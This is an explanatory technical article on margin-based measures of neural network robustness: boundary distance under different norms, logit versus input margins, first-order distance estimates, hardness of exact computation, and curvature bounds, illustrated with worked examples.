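# Distance to the decision boundary and margin-based measures of neural network robustness

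## Distance to the decision boundary and the kinds of margin

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into deer, dogs and horses, or emails into spam and legitimate mail. Neural networks that do this well can often classify a photograph correctly but misclassify a copy whose differences are too small to see. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust at an input if no sufficiently small change to that input alters the decision. An input's distance to the decision boundary measures this robustness as the size of the smallest change that does alter the decision. "Margin" can mean this distance or one of several other quantities, some of them far easier to compute, which can differ from it enormously.

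### Scores, ties and the smallest change

A network receives its input as a list of numbers $x$ (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and computes one score for each class. These scores, before any conversion into probabilities, are the logits $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$, and the network chooses the class with the highest logit. With two classes, the decision depends only on the difference $g(x) = f_1(x) - f_2(x)$. The network chooses class 1 where $g(x)$ is positive and class 2 where it is negative, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where it is zero. With more classes, the boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits are equal. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses the same definition.

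Which change $\delta$ is "smallest" depends on which of several norms is used to measure its size. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, so it suits the case where every pixel may shift a little. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so one large change to one pixel counts as much as many small ones with the same total.

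For two classes, the minimal adversarial perturbation is the solution of

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta)=0,$$

and its size is the boundary distance, also known as the input margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, took this size, in $\ell_2$, as the robustness of a classifier at a point. Strictly, the solution reaches a tie and the decision flips just beyond it, so their algorithm stretches the final change by 2% to get across.

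In a classifier with many classes, let $i$ be the winning class at $x$. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the distance to each rival class $j$ as the size of the smallest $\delta$ for which $f_i(x+\delta) = f_j(x+\delta)$. The distance to the decision boundary is the minimum of these distances. This minimum always falls on a tie for first place. If a third class outscored $i$ and $j$ at their nearest tie, it would have tied with $i$ earlier on the straight path from $x$, since it scored below $i$ at $x$, and its distance would be smaller than that of $j$.

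Practical versions usually also require $x+\delta$ to be a possible input, for instance one with every pixel between 0 and 1. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel include such limits in their definition of the input margin in *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*.

### The linear case, worked exactly

If $g$ is linear, $g(x) = w\cdot x + b$, the distance has a closed formula. A change $\delta$ alters the score by $w\cdot\delta$, so reaching the boundary requires $w\cdot\delta = -g(x)$. Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can achieve:

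$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The $\ell_q$ norm is the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are duals of each other. Since some $\delta$ attains equality, the boundary distance is exactly $|g(x)| / \|w\|_q$. The $\ell_p$ norm measures the change $\delta$, and its dual measures the gradient, which for a linear function is the weight vector $w$.

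At the point (5, 5), the function $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$ has a score of 15 + 20 − 10 = 25 and a gradient of (3, 4).

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Boundary distance | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$: 5 | 25/5 = 5 | (2, 1) |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$: 7 | 25/7 ≈ 3.57 | (10/7, 10/7) |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$: 4 | 25/4 = 6.25 | (5, −1.25) |

The same point and boundary give a different distance, and a different nearest boundary point, under each of the three norms. The $\ell_2$ solution moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight, the $\ell_\infty$ solution moves both by the same amount, and the $\ell_1$ solution changes only $x_2$, the coordinate with the larger weight. A robustness figure therefore can't be interpreted without its norm. Limits on the input can also change the distance. If coordinates could not be negative, the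 $\ell_1$ solution in the table would be out of bounds, and the smallest allowed change would take $x_2$ to 0 and reduce $x_1$ by 5/3, for an $\ell_1$ distance of about 6.67.

For a classifier with several linear scores, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply the same formula to each competing class, dividing the difference in scores by the dual norm of the difference in weights, and take the smallest result. The nearest competing class may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose the scores are 10, 8 and 6, and moving the input one unit in $\ell_2$ can close the gap to the second class by at most 1 and the gap to the third by at most 8. The second class is then at distance 2 and the third at distance 0.5.

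### Three quantities with one name

Mouton and colleagues note that writers use "margin" interchangeably, and often confusingly, for three things. The logit margin, or output margin, is the highest logit minus the second highest, and a single pass through the network gives it exactly. The input margin is the boundary distance. The hidden margin is the equivalent distance for an inner layer, or how far its activations (the numbers it passes to the next layer) would have to move to produce a tie. In an older usage, which Elsayed and colleagues follow, a classifier's margin is the smallest boundary distance over its whole training set.

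These margins all measure distance to the decision boundary, each at a different layer. At the last layer, the activations are the logits. If the top two logits differ by $M$, the smallest $\ell_2$ change that ties them lowers one by $M/2$ and raises the other by $M/2$, which has length $M/\sqrt2$. The logit margin is therefore a distance in logit space, up to a constant factor, but it does not measure how far the logits move when the input moves. For example, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every logit margin ten times larger without moving the decision boundary.

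An input can have a large logit margin and still lie close to the decision boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using an ordinary ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers. For one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, the network's logit margin was 10.2. Under the usual conversion to probabilities, that means odds of about 27,000 to one for the winning class over the runner-up. Changing the photograph by about 0.07 in $\ell_2$ norm reduced the margin to zero.

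The other network was 1-Lipschitz. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, and this network's layers are built to keep that factor to at most 1. Its scores can never move further than its input does, so a logit margin of $M$ guarantees a boundary distance of at least $M/\sqrt2$. At the same photograph the guaranteed distance was about 0.24, which implies a logit margin of about 0.34, or odds of 1.4 to one. The ResNet was far more confident, as confidence is usually measured, but its decision was much easier to overturn. If the ResNet had also been 1-Lipschitz, its margin of 10.2 would have guaranteed a distance of 7.2, roughly a hundred times the distance at which its decision actually failed.

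The logit margin can sometimes substitute for the input margin. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) describes robust models in which the two correlate strongly, both overall and within each class, so a threshold on the logit margin can identify inputs close to the boundary. In other models the correlation varies widely between classes, which makes the logit margin an unreliable substitute. Some input margins must still be measured to determine which kind of model one has.

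### Where the problem came from

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper from a 2013 conference, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended such attacks to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and tried them on detectors of malicious PDF files. They fixed a maximum distance and made the classifier's score as low as possible within it, rather than looking for the nearest boundary point. They argued that a slight change to the threshold would easily defeat an attack that only just crosses the boundary. Researchers still use both forms of the problem, minimizing the distance needed for a fixed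 outcome or finding the worst outcome within a fixed distance.

The minimum-distance form for deep networks comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. They described the exact problem as hard and used an approximate search. On handwritten digits, one of their small networks misclassified every training image after changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (root mean square), or about 1.8 in $\ell_2$ over 784 pixels. Random noise more than four times as large, at 0.3 per pixel, caused errors on only 4.3% of images. This suggests that the boundary was close to the images but that a random step was very unlikely to move towards it.

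Recent measurements suggest that the decision boundary lies close to an image across a large subspace, which is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' interpretation that adversarial examples occupy rare "pockets" of the input space. Random noise still mostly misses the nearby boundary because the full space is so much larger. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched for the closest boundary point to each, then for the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on through dozens of directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary also mostly stayed near between those directions. Networks trained on adversarial examples had larger distances throughout.

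### Why nobody computes it exactly

The hardness results mostly concern networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is on when its input is positive, which it passes on unchanged, and off when its input is negative, which it replaces with zero. The input space divides into regions in which no unit switches on or off. Within each region the network is a single linear function, so finding the nearest tie there is easy.

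The trouble is the number of regions. Two hundred units have $2^{200}$ on-off patterns, about $10^{60}$, though a given network need not realize them all. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) state that the number of regions grows at most like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ for a network with $\ell$ layers, $d$ inputs and at most $n$ units in each hidden layer. For three layers and 100 units per hidden layer, the bound is on the order of $10^8$ regions with two inputs and $10^{40}$ with ten, and an image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs.

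There are strong results against a general algorithm that avoids visiting every region. In 2017 Katz and colleagues argued that checking a ReLU network's possible outputs over a set of inputs is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a large family of problems with no known efficient general method. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in that proof, repaired them, and showed that the problem is already hard with one hidden layer and a single output. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an approximation of the $\ell_1$ boundary distance to within a factor of about $\ln n$, where $n$ is now the total number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons that factor is roughly nine. Froese and colleagues showed that,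 if a standard conjecture about how long hard logic problems take to solve is true, going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method for checking a network's outputs.

All of this is about the worst case. Particular networks can be easier, and exact solvers do finish on small ones.

### Estimates, upper bounds and lower bounds

For larger networks, people compute one of three substitutes, and it matters a great deal which.

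An estimate should be close to the boundary distance but can be too large or too small. The most common is the first-order estimate, which applies the formula for linear functions to a nonlinear one, dividing the score difference by the dual norm of its gradient at $x$. It is too small for $g(x) = x^2 - 1$ at $x = 3$, where the estimate is 8/6, about 1.33, and the true distance is 2. It is too large for $g(x) = \sqrt{x} - 1$ at $x = 9$, where the estimate is 12 and the true distance is 8.

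An adversarial example gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. If a change of size 0.07 flips the decision, the boundary is at most 0.07 away, and a better search may find a smaller change that also flips it. A failed search does not prove that the boundary is farther away than the search reached. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which defences withstand known attacks but later fail against stronger or better-tuned ones.

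A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size, called the certified radius, can alter the decision. This radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The true distance may be much larger, and a certified radius of zero is always valid but gives no information about the distance.

In the ResNet-56 comparison, 0.07 is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, since a tie exists at that distance, while the 1-Lipschitz network's 0.24 is a lower bound. Because the upper bound is smaller than the lower bound, the 1-Lipschitz network's boundary must be further from that photograph. If the upper bound had been 0.3, the comparison would not have shown which network was more robust.

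### From one input to a whole test set

Boundary distance is defined for a single input. To summarize a whole classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the input's $\ell_2$ norm and average the ratios over the data. The more common summary is robust accuracy at a fixed radius $\varepsilon$, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and still labels correctly after any change of size up to $\varepsilon$. A correctly classified input therefore counts toward robust accuracy if its boundary distance exceeds $\varepsilon$.

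Suppose a classifier gets four of five test images right, with boundary distances 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, its robust accuracy at radius 0.06 is 40%, and at radius 0.2 it is 20%. The curve of robust accuracy against radius contains the same information as the list of distances, most of which is lost if only one point is reported. Biggio and Roli recommend drawing the curve because two classifiers' curves can cross, so the one with better ordinary accuracy may be worse once attacks reach a certain strength.

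Bounds on the distance also give bounds on robust accuracy. The fraction of test inputs for which a search fails to find an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ is at least as high as the true robust accuracy. Certified robust accuracy, the fraction of test inputs that are correctly classified with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$, is at most the true value.

Correctness has to be added to these definitions separately, because distance to the boundary does not depend on the true label. It measures only how stable a decision is. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network labels a deer as a horse and the certified radius is large, the certificate guarantees only that the network also misclassifies every input within that radius.

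## Deriving the first-order distance estimate

The first-order estimate uses the network's logits and their gradients at the input $x$. The gradients measure how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of $x$. The estimate assumes that these rates stay constant all the way to the decision boundary. Under that assumption, the network is a linear classifier, so the exact distance formula for linear classifiers applies.

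### One rival class

Let $i$ be the class that the network chooses at $x$, and let $j$ be one rival. Their score difference $g_j(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x)$ is positive at $x$ and zero wherever the two classes tie. The derivation starts by replacing this function with its tangent at $x$:

$$g_j(x+\delta) \approx g_j(x) + \nabla g_j(x)\cdot\delta, \qquad \nabla g_j(x) = \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x).$$

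For the tangent to reach zero, the change must satisfy $\nabla g_j(x)\cdot\delta = -g_j(x)$. As in the linear case, Hölder's inequality then gives

$$g_j(x) = |\nabla g_j(x)\cdot\delta| \le \|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q}.$$

No smaller change can produce a tie on the tangent. To show that a change of exactly this size can, it is enough to write one down. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, did so for the common norms. For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ the changes are

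$$\delta_{(2)} = -\frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g_j(x), \qquad \delta_{(\infty)} = -\frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_1}\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla g_j(x)\big).$$

The dot product of either perturbation with the gradient is $-g_j(x)$, as required, and its norm equals the right-hand side of the inequality. For $\ell_1$, the perturbation changes only the coordinate with the steepest slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a version that covers the norms in between, in which each coordinate moves in proportion to the absolute value of its slope raised to the power $q-1$. With $q=2$, the perturbation is proportional to the gradient. With $q=1$, the power is zero, so every coordinate with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount, in a direction determined by the sign of its slope.

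The $\ell_\infty$ solution is the sign of the gradient because the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel. Once one pixel has changed by some amount, changing the others by the same amount doesn't increase the norm, so the best perturbation changes every pixel by that amount in whichever direction lowers the score difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that if a model relies on many weak features, a single $\ell_\infty$ change can shift all of them in the harmful direction at once. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the score difference is 3 and its slope in each value is only 0.1, up or down, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient is about 307, and in the linear approximation a shift of less than 0.01 per value is enough to reach the boundary. That is about two and a half steps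 on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

The same sign pattern appears in the fast gradient sign method, an attack that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. It moves every pixel by a preset amount in the direction that raises the training loss, instead of solving for the amount needed. Its direction can also differ slightly from the one derived here. For the standard cross-entropy loss at a correctly classified input, the loss gradient is $-\sum_{j\neq i} p_j \nabla g_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability the network assigns to rival $j$. With two classes, this points exactly opposite to $\nabla g_j$. With more, it combines the directions towards all the rivals, weighting the likeliest most heavily.

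### Several rival classes

With more than one rival, the first-order estimate is the smallest of the rivals' distances:

$$\hat d(x) = \min_{j\neq i}\ \frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|_q}.$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the geometry when all the scores are linear. The inputs classified the same way as $x$ then form a polyhedron around it. Each rival class contributes at most one face, and the formula gives the distance to the nearest face.

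Suppose a network with two inputs gives class A a logit of 2, class B a logit of 1 and class C a logit of 0.5. The gradients are (0.3, 0.6) for A, (0, 0.2) for B and (0.3, −0.4) for C.

| Rival | Score difference | Gradient difference | $\ell_2$ estimate | $\ell_\infty$ estimate | $\ell_1$ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 1/0.5 = 2 | 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 |
| C | 1.5 | (0, 1) | 1.5/1 = 1.5 | 1.5/1 = 1.5 | 1.5/1 = 1.5 |

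B has the second-highest score, but the boundary with C is nearer in $\ell_2$. Although the gap between A's and C's scores is 1.5 times the gap between A's and B's, a unit step in the best direction reduces it by twice as much. The smallest change that reaches a boundary is (0, −1.5), which lowers A's score to 1.1 and raises C's to 1.1, while B's is then only 0.7.

In $\ell_\infty$ the order reverses and B is nearer than C, because the slope towards B is spread over both coordinates and this norm lets both move by the full amount. Lowering both by 1.43 ties A and B at about 0.71, with C at 0.64. The choice of norm can therefore change both the estimated distance and which class the estimate identifies as nearest.

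Huang and colleagues warn that the change computed for an individual rival is necessary for that rival to win but may not be sufficient, because a third class can score higher than both. The $\ell_2$ change for B, (−1.2, −1.6), ties A and B at 0.68, but C then scores 0.78 and wins. The smallest change avoids this problem because the nearest tie is always a tie for first place.

Elsayed and colleagues use the true class in place of the predicted one, which changes the estimate only for misclassified inputs. The true class then scores lower than the winning class, so the estimate is negative, and its magnitude approximates how far the input is from being classified correctly.

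### Logits or probabilities

Multiplying every logit by ten also multiplies the logit margin and every gradient by ten, so the factor cancels in the estimate. In the example, the logit margin would rise from 1 to 10, but the $\ell_2$ estimate would stay at 1.5.

The estimate loses this property if the scores are probabilities. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. This preserves the order of the classes, so the decision boundary stays the same, but it curves the score functions on either side of the boundary and so changes the tangents used in the estimate. Suppose the logits in the example are exactly linear, so that the true $\ell_2$ distance is 1.5. The probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and applying the formula to them gives 1.903 for B and 1.906 for C. The resulting estimate is more than a quarter too large and wrongly makes B the nearest class. If the logits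 are multiplied by ten, the network is nearly certain of class A, and the estimate from the probabilities rises to about 2,200.

With two classes the distortion has a simple form. The difference between the probabilities is $\tanh(g/2)$, where $g$ is the difference between the logits, and the formula applied to it gives

$$\frac{\sinh g}{\|\nabla g\|_q} \quad\text{in place of}\quad \frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|_q}, \qquad \sinh g = \frac{e^{g}-e^{-g}}{2}.$$

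For small $g$ the two nearly agree. For large $g$ the numerator grows exponentially, because the gradient of a confident network's probabilities is almost zero.

Huang and colleagues wrote their formula for softmax outputs. Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, observed that softmax saturates quickly and leaves very small gradients, and they linearized the logarithm of the probability instead. Taking the difference of two log-probabilities removes the problem, because the softmax total cancels and $\log p_i - \log p_j = f_i - f_j$, which gives the same estimate as logits. Matyasko and Chau's formula, however, uses the log-probability of a single target class and finds the change that raises that class to a chosen confidence. For high confidences, this change goes well past the boundary.

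Logits are the better choice, but they are not the only valid one. Any function that is zero on the boundary and positive on the input's side describes the same decision, and different functions can give different distance estimates.

### The input or a hidden layer

The derivation also works with the activations $h$ of an inner layer in place of $x$. The score difference in the numerator stays the same, but the gradient is taken with respect to $h$, and the quotient estimates the hidden margin. Huang and colleagues proposed perturbing an inner representation during training, and Elsayed and colleagues later applied the distance formula at any layer. This requires little extra computation because backpropagation already computes the gradient at every inner layer on its way from the output to the input.

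At the last hidden layer of most networks the estimate is exact, apart from any limits on the activations, because the logits are linear functions of those activations. The gradient difference is then just the difference between two rows of weights. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses this exactness to skip the search for a worst-case change during training. With two classes, labels $y=\pm1$, activations $z$ and a linear score $w\cdot z+b$, the hinge loss is $\max(0,\,1-y(w\cdot z+b))$. If an adversary may change $z$ by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst value of the loss is

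$$\max\big(0,\ 1-y(w\cdot z+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big),$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights.

Even an exact hidden-layer margin is not a distance in input space. Multiplying a hidden layer's activations by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing the function the network computes. The nearest activations at which two classes tie may also be ones that no input produces.

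By the chain rule, the gradient at the input is the difference in weights multiplied by the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the hidden activations with respect to the input. The activations can be much more sensitive to some input directions than to others. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, *Neural Expansion* (2026) found that typically only 10 to 15 independent directions, out of 3,072, had a significant effect on the last hidden layer. A hidden margin does not indicate how easily a change in the input can produce the change in activations needed to reach the boundary.

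### Where the formula came from

Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, maximize the two-class linear version of this distance over their training data. The multiclass version for deep networks appeared in two papers in November 2015. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the formula to measure robustness, applying it repeatedly and re-linearizing after each step until the decision changed. Huang and colleagues applied it only once, as a quick way to generate adversarial examples for training.

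Huang and colleagues also tested the resulting directions on a small network that classified 99.1% of held-out handwritten digits correctly. At equal $\ell_2$ size, changes along the formula's direction lowered accuracy slightly more than changes along the loss gradient. Both lowered it far more than changes along the gradient's sign. This is unsurprising because the sign pattern is the best choice for $\ell_\infty$, and the comparison held the $\ell_2$ size fixed.

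The later papers mostly treat the distance itself as a quantity to increase during training. In *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning*, Matyasko and Chau (2017) extended the support vector machine's objective to deep networks and showed that it is equivalent to training against worst-case changes to the input. Elsayed and colleagues credit that paper and Huang's, and their version allows any $\ell_p$ norm and any layer.

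Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, took the $\ell_2$ formula on logits from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and used it to justify penalizing large gradients. Their argument replaces the gradient difference for each pair of classes with one number for the whole network, the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared slopes of all the logits. Since $\|a-b\|_2^2$ is never more than $2(\|a\|_2^2+\|b\|_2^2)$,

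$$\hat d(x) \ \ge\ \frac{\min_{j\neq i}\,\big(f_i(x)-f_j(x)\big)}{\sqrt2\,\|J(x)\|_F}.$$

In the three-class example, the right-hand side is about 0.82, while the estimate is 1.5. Penalizing $\|J\|_F$ involves only $K$ gradients for $K$ classes, whereas an earlier method penalized the difference within each of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs.

### What it costs

A forward pass through the network computes all the logits. A backward pass computes the gradient of one number with respect to every input coordinate. The estimate for one rival class therefore takes one forward and one backward pass, and the full minimum over $K$ classes takes one forward pass and $K-1$ backward passes, or nine backward passes for CIFAR-10 and 999 for a classifier with a thousand classes. Huang and colleagues say the method takes $K$ times as much computation as a loss gradient. Because the two differed little in effectiveness,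 they used the loss gradient in their training experiments.

Checking only the rival with the highest score reduces the work to a single backward pass. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) did this in *Does simple trump complex?* when they reimplemented the method of Elsayed and colleagues. The resulting estimate can be larger than the minimum over all rivals, but never smaller. In the example, it is 2 instead of 1.5.

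Brooks and colleagues also describe a shortcut from a training method called DyART, which merges all the rivals into one smooth score,

$$\frac1\beta\log\sum_{j\neq i} e^{\beta f_j(x)}.$$

This smooth maximum always slightly exceeds the best rival's logit and approaches it as $\beta$ grows. With it, one backward pass covers every class. DyART combines the smooth score with an iterative search for the boundary, and a single tangent should not be expected to match that search. In the three-class example, the first-order estimate on the smooth score is 0.80 with $\beta=1$ and 1.99 with $\beta=10$. It converges to the runner-up's value of 2 as $\beta$ increases, because class C then contributes almost nothing to the tangent at $x$.

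### What kind of number it is

If every score difference is linear and the input is unconstrained, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. Otherwise it gives an estimate that is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on that distance. Jakubovitz and Giryes's inequality is a lower bound on the estimate, so it does not guarantee a minimum distance to the boundary itself.

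The formula is still exact for a ReLU network if the linear region containing $x$ includes every point within distance $\hat d(x)$ of $x$, because the network equals its first-order approximation throughout that region.

Linearity within a region also bounds the $\ell_2$ estimate from above. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) writes each logit in the region as a gradient times the input plus a constant, and shows that the distance to the nearest linearized boundary is at most $\|x\|_2+\lambda$. Here $\lambda$ bounds, for every rival class, the ratio of the difference in constants to the norm of the difference in gradients. In a ReLU network without bias terms the constants are zero, so the estimate is at most $\|x\|_2$. The true distance for such a network has the same bound, because an all-zero input makes every logit zero and ties all the classes.

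Turning the estimate into a guarantee requires a limit on the error of the tangent. Write the score difference exactly, as $g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x)+\nabla g_j(x)\cdot\delta+R_j(\delta)$. If the remainder $R_j(\delta)$ never exceeds $\rho$ in size, Hölder's inequality gives a true lower bound on the distance to a tie with $j$:

$$\|\delta\|_p \ \ge\ \frac{g_j(x)-\rho}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q}.$$

*Neural Expansion* proves a result of this form for the distance to the boundary along one chosen direction, assuming the limit on the remainder.

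The logits and gradients at $x$ cannot determine that limit. For example, the score differences $1-t$, $1-t-90t^2$ and $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is a single number, all have value 1 and slope −1 at $t=0$, so the first-order distance estimate is 1 for each. The first reaches zero at a distance of 1, the second reaches it at 0.1, and the third never reaches zero.

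## How far the first-order estimate can be trusted

The score differences $1-t$, $1-t-90t^2$ and $e^{-t}$ have the same tangent at $t=0$ and differ only in how they curve away from it. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. If the input can move in any direction, curvature is the only source of error in the first-order estimate.

### The direction and size of the error

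For $g(x)=x^2-1$ at $x=2$, the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the estimate is 0.75. The boundary is at $x=1$, so the true distance is 1. The estimate is too small because the slope falls from 4 to 2 on the way to the boundary, and the score therefore drops more slowly than its tangent. For $g(x)=\sqrt{x}-1$ at $x=4$, the score is 1 and the slope is 1/4, so the estimate is 4. The boundary is again at $x=1$, only 3 away. This estimate is too large because the slope rises from 1/4 to 1/2 on the way, and the score reaches zero before its tangent does.

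Both errors shrink as the input approaches the boundary, because the slope has less room to change:

| Score difference | Input | Estimate | Boundary distance | Estimate ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2-1$ | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| $x^2-1$ | 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| $\sqrt x-1$ | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| $\sqrt x-1$ | 1.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 1.05 |

Whether the estimate is too low or too high therefore depends on which way the score curves. A convex function, which curves upwards like $x^2-1$, never falls below its tangent, so the estimate is a lower bound on the distance. A concave function, which curves downwards like $\sqrt x-1$, never rises above its tangent, so the estimate is an upper bound. Both bounds hold for any number of inputs and any norm. They rarely help with a deep network, because its score difference usually curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

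Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derived limits on the error that apply in either case. Let $m$ be the score difference at the input, $G$ the dual norm of its gradient, and $L$ the most that the gradient can change per unit of movement. A step of size $s$ lowers the score by at most $Gs+\tfrac12Ls^2$, and a step in the best direction lowers it by at least $Gs-\tfrac12Ls^2$. No tie can occur while $Gs+\tfrac12Ls^2<m$, and one must have occurred once $Gs-\tfrac12Ls^2\ge m$. Solving the two quadratic equations gives a lower and an upper limit on the true distance $d$. In terms of the estimate $\hat d=m/G$ and the ratio $k=L\hat d/G$, they are

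$$\frac{\sqrt{1+2k}-1}{k}\,\hat d\ \le\ d\ \le\ \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2k}}{k}\,\hat d,$$

where the upper limit exists only if $k\le\tfrac12$. The ratio $k$ is the largest change in the gradient that could occur over the estimated distance, as a fraction of the gradient itself.

| $k$ | Distance is at least | Distance is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.95\,\hat d$ | $1.06\,\hat d$ |
| 0.5 | $0.83\,\hat d$ | $2\,\hat d$ |
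| 1 | $0.73\,\hat d$ | no limit |
| 10 | $0.36\,\hat d$ | no limit |
| 100 | $0.13\,\hat d$ | no limit |

For $x^2-1$ at $x=2$, $k$ is 0.375 and the limits are 0.65 and 1. The true distance is 1, equal to the upper limit. For $1-t-90t^2$, $k$ is 180 and the lower limit is 0.1, which is the true distance. For $e^{-t}$ with $t\ge0$, $k$ is 1, so there is no upper limit, and the function never reaches zero. When curvature is strong, the score can level off before it reaches the decision boundary.

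### A small network measured directly

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) compared the estimate with boundary points found by numerical optimization. The network classified CIFAR-10 images as ships or planes and had 12 fully connected hidden layers with a smooth activation function. Its inputs were not pixels but 200 wavelet coefficients, which describe an image through patterns at several scales. It classified 84% of test images correctly.

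The estimate was too small by about a factor of 2 for images less than 0.01 from the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for images farther away. When the estimate is 20 times too small, the slope at the image is 20 times the average slope between the image and the boundary.

The direction of the gradient was much more useful than the estimated length. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched along the gradient's direction from each image for the point where the two classes tied, a one-dimensional search that takes little compute. The distance they found averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest boundary point they knew of. But for 7% of the images, the line left the set of valid images before reaching a boundary. The angle between the gradient and the direction to the closest known point also tended to grow with distance.

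The network's outputs were softmax probabilities, but Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not write out the expression they linearized. Softmax saturation cannot explain why their estimate was too small, because saturation makes the estimate larger. An estimate from the logits would have been no better and probably even smaller.

The factor of 2 near the boundary is odd, because for a smooth score the ratio of estimate to distance should approach 1 there. Either this network's score still curves sharply within 0.01 of the boundary, or the calculation included a constant factor. For example, the calculation would halve every estimate if it compared one probability with ½ but divided by the gradient of the difference between the two probabilities. The larger errors would then be closer to a factor of 10 than 20.

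The factor of 20 comes from one small network with two classes, 200 inputs and an unusual activation function. It does not justify multiplying the estimate by 20, or by any other factor, for an image classifier.

### Following the gradient to the boundary

Searching along the gradient has some theory behind it. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result about the $\ell_2$ distance $t$ from an input to the first boundary point on the line along its gradient. This $t$ can never be less than the boundary distance $d$. For any factor $\rho$ between $\sqrt2$ and 2, there is a neighbourhood of the boundary, of some width $\sigma$, in which

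$$d\ \le\ t\ \le\ \rho\,d.$$

The theorem is about the distance found by the search, not the first-order estimate.

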